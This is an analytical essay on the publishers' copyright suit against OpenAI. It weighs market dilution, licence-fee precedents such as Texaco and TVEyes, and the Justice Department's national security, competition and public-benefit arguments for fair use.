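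The Times's growth doesn't prove the absence of harm, because the company might have grown faster without ChatGPT. It also sells games, recipes and sports coverage, which can do well while demand for news falls. Goldfarb's study is more useful because it is designed to isolate ChatGPT's effect, but it can still miss some losses that matter to the dilution theory. For example, an AI-written news site could draw away Denver Post readers who have never used ChatGPT, and comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would not reveal that loss.

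The publishers' own figures are mostly redacted. One that remains comes from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. He said that in June 2025 OpenAI's crawlers collected 1,500 pages for every visitor OpenAI sent back, compared with 18 for Google. This shows that publishers get very little traffic in exchange for their pages, but it doesn't measure how many visitors they lost. PPC Land also mentions a randomised study in which Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. That is stronger evidence that immediate answers keep people from visiting the source, though it concerns another company's product and, again, retrieval.

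OpenAI has the better public evidence on traffic. The publishers' argument that the defendants bear the burden of proof could matter a great deal if Stein finds the evidence inconclusive.

### Evidence of a flood

The publishers' evidence of dilution concerns "pink slime", their term for poor-quality sites that imitate local newspapers and publish plagiarised or reworked material. Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025) reports that the publishers asked the court in September 2025 to order OpenAI to hand over documents about such sites, which they said were taking traffic and revenue from reputable publishers.

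In their summary judgment brief, the publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles through OpenAI's paid service would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. According to PPC Land, the Times spends close to $2 billion a year on about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. The publishers also say that an operation called Prism News runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

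These figures show how easily someone could flood the market, but not how many readers or advertisers have moved. A cheap article is a poor replacement for an investigation, because a model can't knock on doors or persuade an official to leak a document. Cheap articles could do more damage to routine coverage of sports results, weather and new products, where readers care less about who wrote the article. The publishers would also have to connect the harm to OpenAI's use of their articles. If a model trained without the Times could write pink slime just as well, copying the Times did not cause the harm.

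The book authors had more systematic evidence but gave it up. The Authors Guild says that a "torrent" of AI-generated books has reached the market since ChatGPT's release. To support the dilution argument, the book authors relied on *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14,419 self-published novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through AI-detection software and matched the results to daily sales records.

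A novel counted as having substantial AI text if the software flagged more than a quarter of it. Such novels made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue around each book's launch. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

The study's most dramatic finding is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it began almost empty and accumulated older titles over time. Because older titles usually sell less each quarter, average revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

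A fairer comparison in the study counts each book's revenue over the same period, from advance orders to 90 days after release. Average revenue was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genres, and in seven when only novels with no detected AI text were counted. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which AI had reached latest and least, and where revenue per human-written book rose 35%. As Chakrabarty and colleagues say, dilution would produce this pattern, but they describe their evidence as observational. Readers' tastes or Amazon's policies could have changed at the same time.

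OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to exclude the study, alleging that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it. The plaintiffs and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. On 2 October the plaintiffs said they would no longer rely on the study. By 6 October nobody opposed the motion, and Stein barred the plaintiffs from citing the study and struck a related report by another of their experts (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). He did not decide who had paid for the research or whether it was sound.

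The order covers only the authors' class cases and leaves their other evidence of market harm in place. It also has limited relevance to the newspapers, since a study of romance and horror novels would be weak evidence about news. But the authors have lost their most direct measurement of dilution, and plaintiffs who argue that theory without evidence can lose, as they did in *Kadrey*.

### A scoop summarised by a chatbot

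Suppose the Times reveals that a mayor took bribes from a builder, and a reader asks ChatGPT what the mayor did. ChatGPT fetches the article and answers in four sentences of its own, giving the amounts, the dates and a link to the Times. The reader has learned what she wanted to know, so she doesn't click the link.

When a reader gets the facts from a chatbot's answer instead of visiting the Times, the paper loses a visit because of its own reporting. If enough readers do this, it will have less money for its next investigation. But in the Department's view, the answer causes no market harm because it contains only facts. The Google Books decision supports this view, as does Judge Stein's 2025 ruling on abridged articles, which OpenAI cites.

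Two binding decisions show what would change the result. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), The Nation obtained former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and quickly published an article about them. Time magazine then cancelled its plan to publish an excerpt and withheld $12,500 it still owed the publisher. The Supreme Court ruled against The Nation because the article used about 300 of Ford's own words. The Nation could have freely reported the facts, even though that might also have spoiled Time's exclusive.

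In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the Second Circuit rejected the fair use defence of a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. It held that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' structure and much of their wording. ChatGPT's answer about the mayor could face a similar ruling if it followed the Times's account paragraph by paragraph, but almost certainly not if it gave only the bare facts in four sentences.

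Fiction is different because a detailed summary of a novel can take the plot and characters that the author invented, while nobody owns the facts about the mayor's crimes. Hershberger (2025), in *Consolidated Lawsuit Against OpenAI Will Go Forward*, reports that OpenAI compared the two kinds of summary in a failed attempt to have the authors' case dismissed.

The dilution theory would not help the Times much with its scoop either. It concerns the writing ability a model acquires in training, but ChatGPT got the information about the mayor by fetching a page. Even if OpenAI licensed every article in its training data, or replaced the Times's articles with other text, ChatGPT could still give readers the news about the bribes.

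## Whether lost licence fees count as market harm

The publishers say they lost readers and also the licence fees OpenAI could have paid them. Some developers do pay to use publishers' archives, and the Times has an AI licensing deal with Amazon. If publishers sell permission to train, a developer that trains without it has taken their product without paying.

The argument about lost licence fees is attractive to the publishers because it requires no evidence about regurgitation, lost visits or AI-written articles. They need only show that a market for training licences exists and that OpenAI didn't pay.

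### The circularity problem

The argument that lost licence fees count as market harm assumes its conclusion. If a newspaper charges $200 for permission to quote three paragraphs, a critic who quotes them without asking owes the $200 only if the quotation isn't fair use, which is the question before the court. Defendants who plead fair use have almost never paid for the use in dispute, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would nearly always favour the copyright owner.

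Courts can't ignore licence fees altogether, though. If a studio filmed a novel without permission, sales of the book might increase, and the novelist's main loss would be the fee for the film rights.

The Second Circuit's compromise, which binds Judge Stein, is to count only lost fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Fees for film rights clearly count, but fees for permission to write a hostile review do not, because authors are unlikely to license attacks on their own work, as the Supreme Court observed in *Campbell*. Training licences are too new to be traditional, so the publishers have to show that the market for them is reasonable or was likely to develop.

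### Photocopies at Texaco

The court set that limit in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco circulated scientific journals among its 400 to 500 research scientists, who photocopied articles to keep. Eighty-three publishers sued. To avoid investigating everyone's photocopying, both sides agreed to pick one scientist at random. He was a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering, and the publishers chose eight articles from his files, five of which he had never used.

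Judge Jon Newman, writing for the majority, accepted that Texaco would have bought somewhat more subscriptions if it had not photocopied articles, but he considered this weak evidence that the articles themselves had lost value. He gave more weight to lost licence fees. The publishers sold photocopying permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit that offered companies an annual licence for a flat fee and divided the money among publishers. Many large corporations had signed up, and Texaco appeared to be paying the Center royalties.

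Texaco raised the circularity objection. Newman answered that an unauthorised use is "less fair" when there is a ready way to pay for it and "more fair" when there isn't. He wrote that the reasoning becomes circular only if the availability of payment is "conclusive against fair use", so he treated the licensing market as one consideration among several. Texaco lost on three of the four fair use factors.

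Newman's answer only partly solves the problem. Companies may have bought photocopying licences partly because they feared lawsuits, so the court was deciding a legal rule by looking at a market that depended to some extent on that rule. Judge Dennis Jacobs warned in dissent that the majority had ended fair-use photocopying for a large number of journals. Newman replied that the ruling covered only systematic copying by an institution where licences were available, and he declined to say what would happen if they were not.

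Newman also had evidence that Congress approved of the market. Congressional committees had suggested creating an efficient system for licensing photocopies, and the publishers then built one. Licensing for AI training has no comparable endorsement, since the White House's proposal on collective licensing leaves open when a licence is required.

### Television clips at TVEyes

Jacobs later wrote the majority opinion, which Newman joined, in another case about lost licence fees, the Second Circuit's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018). TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and charged clients about $500 a month to search the recordings and watch clips. Jacobs repeated the limit from *Texaco* and found that Fox's claim satisfied it. Clients were paying TVEyes well for searchable clips, so there was a "plausibly exploitable market" for them, and TVEyes had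 kept money that Fox could have earned. Fox had allegedly refused to sell TVEyes a licence, but Jacobs held that a failed negotiation gave TVEyes no right to copy for free.

In *Video News Aggregator Loses Fair Use Defense*, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that the court "embraces this circularity". The criticism is fair, because Jacobs used the defendant's commercial success to prove that the plaintiff had a market to lose. By that reasoning, the publishers could cite ChatGPT's revenue as evidence that OpenAI would have paid for their articles.

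*TVEyes* is a better precedent for the publishers on retrieval than on training. The company's clients watched clips of up to ten minutes from Fox's broadcasts, usually long enough for a whole news segment. OpenAI does not copy articles into a training set for anyone to read, so training is more like building TVEyes's searchable database, on which the court expressed no view, than supplying the clips. If ChatGPT fetched an article and gave a user most of its text, that would be much more like supplying the clips.

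### No market for transformative uses

Other Second Circuit decisions favour OpenAI. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced seven images from Grateful Dead posters and tickets, at reduced size, in an illustrated history of the band. It had asked the copyright owner for permission, but they couldn't agree on a fee. The owner argued that it had lost licensing income. The court held that the book's use of the images as historical records was transformative, and that an owner cannot take control of a transformative use merely by offering to sell licences for it. It distinguished *Texaco* because the photocopying there had not been transformative.

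The court applied a similar rule in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), holding that lost licence fees count only if the use substitutes for the original. Searching the text of library books did not substitute for the books, so the authors could not claim the fees they might have charged for it. In the Google Books case a year later, the court also rejected a claim to licensing income from search and snippets.

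In *TVEyes*, Jacobs acknowledged, citing *Bill Graham*, that a copyright owner cannot demand a licence for a use that would not otherwise infringe. He still counted Fox's lost fees as market harm, even though he thought the clip service was "at least somewhat transformative".

A court can still count lost licence fees as market harm when a use is modestly transformative, as in *TVEyes*, but greater transformation can rule those fees out, as in *Bill Graham*. No court has specified exactly how much transformation is enough to exclude them.

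### How courts have treated training licences

Both California judges who ruled on language models in 2025 refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria reasoned that counting lost fees for transformative uses would be circular.

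The Justice Department criticises Chhabria's separate theory of market dilution but omits his ruling on licence fees, which would have helped OpenAI.

Bibas reached the opposite result in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that he held "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools. He had already found that Ross's use was not transformative, so he could count the fees without contradicting the rule in *Bill Graham*. His decision is therefore of little help in cases where a court considers the use highly transformative.

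Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross had harmed both Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market for training licences, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of bad faith, saying it had obtained the headnotes through a contractor after being refused a licence. In *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) expected the court's treatment of market harm to matter for the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, despite the differences between the products.

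When the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision, Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross competed directly with Westlaw, which had already lost some customers to it. Losing customers this way would be market harm even if nobody could sell headnotes as training data. The appeal ruling therefore supports the publishers' argument about direct competition better than their claim to licence fees.

| Decision | The use | How transformative the court thought it was | Lost licence fees counted? |
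|---|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* (1994) | Photocopying articles for scientists' files | Not transformative | Yes |
| *Bill Graham* (2006) | Reproducing concert images in a history book | Transformative | No |
| *HathiTrust* (2014) | Making library books searchable | Highly transformative | No |
| *TVEyes* (2018) | Selling access to television clips | Somewhat transformative | Yes |
| *Bartz* (2025) | Training a language model | Highly transformative | No |
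| *Kadrey* (2025) | Training a language model | Highly transformative | No |
| *Ross*, trial court (2025) | Training a legal search engine | Not transformative | Yes |

In these cases, whether lost licence fees count as market harm depends on how the court decides the first factor. The publishers' licensing argument is therefore unlikely to defeat fair use if Stein finds training highly transformative, but it could strengthen their case considerably if he doesn't.

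### The gap in the Department's argument

The Justice Department objects to licence fees on policy grounds early in its filing. It says compulsory fees would favour the largest technology companies and serve as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". This prediction about the AI industry does not establish whether an unpaid fee counts as harm under the fourth factor.

The Department discusses the fourth factor over seven pages without explaining how to treat lost licence fees. The filing, published in full as The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), does not cite *Texaco* or *TVEyes*. It also does not cite *Bill Graham* or *HathiTrust*, which support the Department's side.

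The Department's rule on substitutes implies that an unpaid training fee doesn't count as market harm if the training copy gives the public nothing to read in place of the article. *HathiTrust* directly supports that reasoning. But Jacobs treated lost licence fees as harm in *TVEyes*, which came after the Google Books decision from which the Department takes its rule, so a lawyer defending the rule needs to explain why training is different. The Department could have explained briefly that TVEyes delivered Fox's broadcasts to its clients, whereas OpenAI's training copies deliver no articles to anyone.

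A footnote makes the omission worse for OpenAI, because in it the Department "takes no position" on whether licensing would be "financially or logistically feasible". Feasibility matters under *Texaco* because an unlicensed use looks fairer when there is no practical way to pay. OpenAI would have a good argument that no workable market existed if developers could not realistically find and pay the owners of billions of web pages, but the Department chose not to make that argument.

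In the same footnote, the Department says that publishers can sell, and have sold, developers special access to real-time, paywalled and proprietary material. The publishers can cite this as an admission that developers pay for journalism, but the admission is limited because buying access is different from buying permission to train. A developer might pay for a live feed of Times articles because it can't get them otherwise, even if the law lets it train on every article it has lawfully obtained. To use an existing deal as evidence of a training market, the publishers need to show that the developer was paying for the right to train.

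### The Department's own earlier answer

The Justice Department had considered *Texaco* before, in a 1999 opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In the 1990s, the Copyright Clearance Center tried to sell photocopying licences to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department asked whether an agency ever needed one. Moss (1999), in *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*, concluded that government photocopying would often, but not always, be fair use.

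Moss recognised the circularity. He wrote that harm to a market for fees could "by definition" exist whenever someone refuses to pay, so its existence alone is not significant. Its significance depends on how large it is and whether it would discourage people from creating and publishing new work.

Under his test, OpenAI's case would be strongest for old articles, since reporters in 1962 were not writing in the hope of AI licence fees. For recent and future work, fees from AI developers could give a newspaper more reason to pay for reporting. Stein would need evidence of how much the publishers earn from training licences compared with what their journalism costs.

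Moss's opinion concerned photocopying by the government and doesn't bind Stein, but it shows that the Department could have addressed *Texaco* while defending a broad view of fair use.

Moss also cautioned agencies against routinely buying licences for copying that was already fair use, because a court might later treat this practice as evidence that unlicensed copying was unfair. OpenAI faces that risk with each training licence it buys. It can argue that a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit without conceding that the law requires payment. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in *Campbell*, where 2 Live Crew had asked for permission before releasing its parody.

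### What the gap means for Stein

Stein must apply the Second Circuit's decisions whether or not the Department mentions them. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance cites one of them, *Texaco*, in an amicus brief arguing that "Robust Licensing Markets for AI Training Exist". According to Axios, the Times says Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent should govern the case, while OpenAI cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. OpenAI does not have to rely on those California decisions on licence fees, because the Second Circuit applied much the same rule in *Bill Graham* and *HathiTrust*, which bind Stein.

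If Stein counts licence fees, the two sides can still disagree about timing. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so it had gathered their training data by then, but it didn't agree to license news stories from the Associated Press until July 2023. OpenAI can argue that no established market existed when it did the earlier copying. The publishers can answer that the Second Circuit also counts markets that are "likely to be developed", and that the later deals show the market for training data was likely to develop. Their answer is weakest for the earliest models, since few people in 2019 expected newspapers to sell training data.

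Licensing is also more feasible with some owners than with others. The Times could license millions of articles in one contract, subject to any rights that freelancers or news agencies hold, but nobody could sign contracts with the owners of every blog and forum post in Common Crawl. Newman stressed in *Texaco* that a licence was available for the particular journal Chickering had copied, so Stein could find a workable market for the newspapers' archives without finding one for the web as a whole.

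Any uncertainty about the market could hurt OpenAI because the Second Circuit placed the burden of proving fair use on the defendant in both *Texaco* and *TVEyes*. The publishers therefore don't have to prove that every training licence they might have offered would have sold.

If Stein considers training only modestly transformative, OpenAI will have to distinguish *TVEyes*, and the Department has given it no help in doing so. That omission matters little if he accepts the Department's claim that training is "exceedingly transformative", because *Bill Graham* would then defeat most of the licensing argument.

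## National security, competition and public benefit as arguments for fair use

The Justice Department also argues that a ruling against OpenAI that required licenses for training material would weaken national security, leave AI to a few very large companies and deprive the public of a useful tool. Judge Stein can weigh some public benefits under the fourth fair use factor, but he has much less room to consider security or competition among AI developers.

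The US Department of Justice puts most of its security and competition arguments in the opening section, where it describes the government's interest. It discusses public benefit near the end, as part of its argument about market harm. It tries to bring security into the fair use analysis only there, in a single sentence claiming that the creative benefits of language models "often overlap with national security interests".

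### National security

The Department argues that AI is important to defence and that a licensing requirement would make it much harder to build a strong AI industry in the United States. It says the requirement would also give an advantage to foreign adversaries, who want the same technology and would not have to pay for licences.

The Department argues that AI is important to defence, citing an April 2022 web page from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Office listed uses such as analysing intelligence, improving drones and robotic ships, and recommending targets for missile strikes. It warned that failing to "adopt and effectively integrate" AI could hinder national security.

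Few people would dispute that AI matters to defence, but the Office was warning about adoption, and the armed forces could be slow to adopt it however good OpenAI's models are. The warning, published seven months before ChatGPT came out, has nothing to do with the price of training data.

The Department writes only that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation", whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. It gives no evidence of how much licensing would slow developers down, so a judge can't tell whether licences would delay a new model by a week or by several years.

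The argument about foreign rivals is better. American copyright law generally does not reach copying that takes place abroad, so a Chinese developer could train on the Times's archive in China with little risk of liability in an American court. The Department names no country, but its critics assume it means China. Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, concedes that labs in hostile countries probably wouldn't pay for licenses. Shah (2026), in *Ziff Davis CEO*, asks whether Americans should give up their respect for intellectual property because their adversaries have. That is a reasonable question about values, but American developers would still be at a disadvantage if they had to pay for licenses.

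In *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, Alan Shimel (2026), who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, objects that the government is asking private companies to supply a public need for free. He writes that if the country needs his property to win the AI race, it "can pay the invoice". He adds that Congress has created no national security exception to copyright and hasn't made competition with China a fifth fair use factor. The statute's list of four factors is not exhaustive, however, which weakens his point about a fifth factor.

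The law on government copying supports Shimel's point about payment. Section 1498, which the Department says does not apply to OpenAI's copying, gives owners compensation when a contractor infringes copyright on the government's behalf. It shows that when Congress considered the government's need for copyrighted works, it chose to let the government use them and pay the owners. The section covers only infringement, so it doesn't show that training is unlawful.

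The Supreme Court rejected a related argument in *Harper & Row*, the case about President Ford's memoirs. *The Nation* magazine had stressed how much the public needed to know what Ford wrote, but the Court said that copyright does not protect works less when they are "of greatest importance to the public". The Department could reply that it is relying on the importance of AI, not of the articles. Still, the decision makes it hard to argue that the Times should lose its rights because the country needs its journalism.

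Shimel also sees a contradiction in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill that treats the unauthorised extraction of an American model's capabilities as a threat to intellectual property and national security. The bill's supporters can say that the rivals it targets evade contracts and technical or geographic restrictions, but the publishers make a similar complaint about OpenAI, which they say ignored their terms of use.

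Even some people who believe training is fair use give little weight to the security argument. Mike Masnick calls it "pretty weak" and unnecessary in Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026). *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) describes the Department's warnings about innovation, competition and security as a "policy overlay" on its legal analysis.

### What the law requires abroad

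The Department compares American developers with rivals in countries that "do not consistently respect" American intellectual property. It doesn't mention the European Union, where OpenAI also sells its models and the law is in some ways stricter than the Department wants American law to be.

The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) explains that EU law has no general fair use defence, only a fixed list of exceptions. One allows text and data mining, the copying of works for automated analysis, but a developer needs permission if the copyright owner has opted out.

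The EU's AI Act builds on that opt-out. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. According to recital 106 of the Act, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. (A recital explains a law's purpose but does not itself create a duty.)

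In November 2025, a Munich court also ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that GPT-4 had memorised. The judges treated the stored lyrics as copies and refused to apply the text and data mining exception to them. An appeal is pending, but if the ruling stands, OpenAI could win in New York and still have to change how it trains the models it sells in Europe.

The European approach partly addresses the Department's concern about foreign rivals. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has the same duty as OpenAI, because the EU regulates the sale of the model as well as the copying. Congress could attach similar conditions to selling models in the United States. That would protect American developers from cheaper competition at home, but it would not affect a foreign army that trains a model for its own use.

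Japan is a more helpful comparison for the Department. Since 2019, Japanese law has allowed developers to copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the expression, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. If the United States generally required licences, it would be stricter than at least one close ally. China's position is less clear because its 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit developers from infringing intellectual property when they train models. The advantage the Department fears therefore depends on weak enforcement of those rules, and the Department provides no evidence about how they are enforced.

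### Competition among AI developers

The Department predicts that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies "might have the capital" to pay for them. Those companies would then control the training of language models, and most of the fees would go to "old mainstream media companies" because they own the most articles. The Department argues that if training stayed free of licence fees, language models would help independent publishers compete with the large ones.

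Masnick calls this "the whole ballgame". He thinks many people oppose fair use for AI because they want to punish the biggest companies, but that a ruling against fair use would protect those companies from competition. He argues that smaller developers would disappear, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Shah replies that the price of computing already keeps new companies out. OpenAI has told investors it expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030. He compares this with royalties and licence payments in the American music industry, which total less than $20 billion a year, and says a similar sum for news would be a "rounding error" for AI companies. He also complains that the Department did not try to estimate what licences would cost.

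The last complaint is justified, but "rounding error" is an exaggeration. If OpenAI spent the $750 billion evenly over five years, $20 billion would be about 13% of its annual computing bill. But several developers would share the cost, so each would pay less.

Shah's argument is most convincing for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to build with or without licences. It is less convincing for smaller models. If a university laboratory could train a modest model for $2 million, and publishers charged every developer a flat $5 million for their archives, the laboratory's costs would more than triple. If publishers instead charged a share of revenue, a laboratory with no sales would pay nothing. The effect of licensing on competition therefore depends on how publishers set their fees, which the Department does not discuss.

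A fair use ruling would also help the largest companies. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) notes that the Department's argument against market dilution would undercut claims that book publishers have recently brought against Google and Meta. A Times spokesperson accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*). The benefit to large companies doesn't refute the Department's competition argument, because free training material can save Google money and still matter more to a small rival.

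The claim about old media companies is harder to defend. They own more articles, so a fee per article would favour them, but Shimel points out that large publishers already have an advantage when licensing is voluntary. News Corp and the Financial Times can negotiate with OpenAI, whereas a small publisher can't inspect a model's training data or pay for a federal lawsuit. He says no AI company has paid Techstrong for training on its work. Shah adds that collective schemes in the music industry pay individual songwriters as well as large companies.

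One of the Department's own examples also shows a small business losing income. The Department says that a writer with little money can use a language model to produce an illustration that "otherwise might require a photographer or license". The writer benefits, but the photographer loses a sale, and a freelance photographer is not an old mainstream media company. Under the Department's theory of market harm, that loss would count only if the image closely resembled one of the photographer's own.

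Stein probably cannot weigh any of this. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, which here is the market for articles, not language models. Courts have sometimes considered competition more broadly. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit objected when Sega used copyright to keep rival game makers off its console. But Sega owned the copyright and wanted to protect its own market. The Department, by contrast, is worried about a shortage of competitors to OpenAI, and the Times does not sell a rival to ChatGPT.

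### Public benefit under *Google v. Oracle*

The public benefit argument has a firmer legal basis. The Department says that language models help people write, compose, edit and do research, that training makes this possible, and that these benefits far outweigh any loss to publishers.

It relies on *Google v. Oracle*, where the Supreme Court wrote that judges must consider "the public benefits the copying will likely produce". The Court asked two questions about those benefits:

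1. Are they related to copyright's concern with the production of new expression?
2. How important are they compared with the money the owner is likely to lose, taking into account where the loss comes from?

The Court offered the first question as an example, so it did not limit judges to creative benefits. It also said the questions would not be relevant in every case.

The Department overstates the role of public benefit in Google v. Oracle. It presents the risk of "creativity-related harms to the public" as the reason the fourth factor favoured Google. The Supreme Court also cited the sources of the Java owner's lost revenue and doubt about whether the company could have competed in smartphones, and it found the three reasons persuasive "when taken together". A jury had also heard the evidence and found for Google, whereas OpenAI is asking Judge Stein to rule without a trial.

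The second question could help either side. The Court gave less weight to Oracle's losses because much of Java's value came from programmers' effort in learning it. The value the Times stands to lose comes from its own journalists' work, which gives it a stronger claim to protection. But if readers leave because ChatGPT tells them the facts, the Department can answer that the loss comes from the use of facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

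The Department's examples satisfy the Court's first question to different degrees, and some have little to do with newspaper articles.

| Benefit the Department claims | Does it produce new expression or knowledge? | Does it depend on copying news articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with stories, songs, scripts and journalism | Yes | Partly, because a model learns from good prose, though no single publisher's articles are essential |
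| Discoveries in mathematics and science | Yes | Probably very little |
| Analysis for national security officials | Only indirectly, because much of it never reaches the public | Yes, in the Department's own example |

As evidence of scientific benefits, the Department cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry and Anthropic's report that its Claude models were speeding up protein design and analytical chemistry. These are advances in knowledge, and the Constitution gives "the Progress of Science" as a purpose of copyright. But neither example shows what the public would lose if OpenAI had to pay the Times.

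Most of the Department's evidence is about the benefits of language models rather than the benefits of the copying, which is what the Court asked about. If OpenAI could have built an equally good model from licensed and out-of-copyright text, unlicensed copying mainly saved it money. The Department could reply that any owner can say a model doesn't need its works, but the model would suffer if every owner withheld permission. To support that reply, the Department would need to show that developers could not license enough text, but it takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. Sag believes licensing can't extend to billions of works, and says the Department should have explained this better.

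The examples from journalism are weaker than those from science. The Department says that Times writers use language models to "conceptualize and edit" articles. Its source is a Futurism story whose headline describes a "Stern Warning" from the Times to its freelancers about using AI. Jason Kint, who heads a trade association of digital publishers, makes the more basic point that a newspaper can use AI and still be harmed by the copying that helped build it. In *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it*, Kint (2026) also rejects the growth in the Times's overall traffic as proof that the copying did no harm.

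The Department's other example is Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who used a language model to help him challenge common claims about how much water data centres consume. The Department says he also used it to criticise the Times, but the Masley essay it cites dates from January 2025, six months before the Times article in question. The criticism of that article appears in a later piece by two other writers, who drew on Masley's research and commentary. Masley's work is still a fair example of someone outside a large newsroom using AI to contribute to a public debate, but it is one person's experience, and the Department does not say how much the model added to what he already knew.

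A court also has to consider long-term benefits. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, which binds Stein, the Second Circuit accepted that free digital books helped readers but called the Archive's view of the public interest shortsighted, because authors have less reason to write if others can give their books away. The comparison is imperfect, since the Archive lent whole books and OpenAI does not, but the concern about incentives could still apply to news. Kint describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every AI company needs reliable journalism to keep being produced, but each would rather take it for free and let the others pay.

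### Whether national security counts as a public benefit

The Department argues under the fourth fair use factor that language models benefit security officials, among others, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*. The Department gives the example of an official who uses a model to draw inferences from facts such as those in Times articles.

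Nobody owns those facts, so the official may use them freely. But an official who wants to know what the Times has reported wants much the same thing as any other reader, and the government can buy a subscription. The example suggests that the articles are valuable to the government, which is as much a reason to pay for them as to excuse the copying.

Security also fits poorly with the Court's first question. Faster intelligence assessments and better drones may be very valuable, but they have little to do with encouraging new expression. Stein could still consider security, because the Court did not rule out other kinds of benefit. But giving security much weight would extend *Google v. Oracle*, where the Court was concerned with programmers' ability to create new software.

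The Department's security argument supports limiting the remedy to damages much better than it supports a finding of fair use. Waldvogel reports that the Times wants damages and a court order halting the use of its articles. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) and the Second Circuit's decision in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), a judge must consider the public interest before granting an injunction in a copyright case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court gave great weight to national defence when it applied that test and lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training. If OpenAI lost, Judge Stein could let it keep operating its models and make it pay damages.

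### Whether Congress should decide

The Department argues against the dilution theory by saying that a "wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" should be left to elected representatives. The publishers can use the same argument against the Department's predictions about foreign rivals, licence fees and market concentration, because Congress is better able than a judge to study those subjects. The argument does not settle the dispute, because which side is asking for the rewriting depends on what fair use already allows.

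Both sides had a precedent in *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in the music they played. The Court acknowledged that manufacturers were profiting from compositions without paying, but left that problem to Congress. The Department could cite the case as one in which judges declined to expand copyright for a new machine.

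Congress responded the next year by giving composers the right to payment. It feared that one large manufacturer would buy up exclusive rights and monopolise the business, so once a composer had allowed one recording of a song, it let any company make its own for two cents a copy. The publishers can point out that Congress dealt with the threat to competition by setting a low price, and still required payment. A similar law for AI would be harder to carry out, because someone would have to identify and pay the owners of billions of works.

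### Doubts about the government's motives

Masnick agrees with the Department about fair use but argues that it has lost its credibility with judges by filing bad arguments in bad cases. Judges normally presume that government officials act properly, but he expects them to be sceptical of the Department even when, as here, he thinks it is right.

Some of the suspicion comes from the administration's dealings with the press. Trump sued the Times for defamation in 2025, and the Department's remark about "old mainstream media companies" sounds more like a political complaint than a point of copyright law. Besides the Department's interventions for Paramount and Children's Health Defense, Fischer and Flynn mention the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna. The Department and the Federal Communications Commission approved the merger unusually close together in March 2026, and the companies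 completed it almost immediately.

Other critics suspect that the Department is helping the AI industry. Shimel notes that OpenAI asked the government in March 2025 to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted material and linked the request to competition with China. The Department made a similar argument in court eighteen months later. Shimel accepts that this sequence doesn't prove OpenAI had any part in the filing. Kint quotes Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's legal movement, who called the security argument "un-American and absurd" and urged the Department to withdraw its statement.

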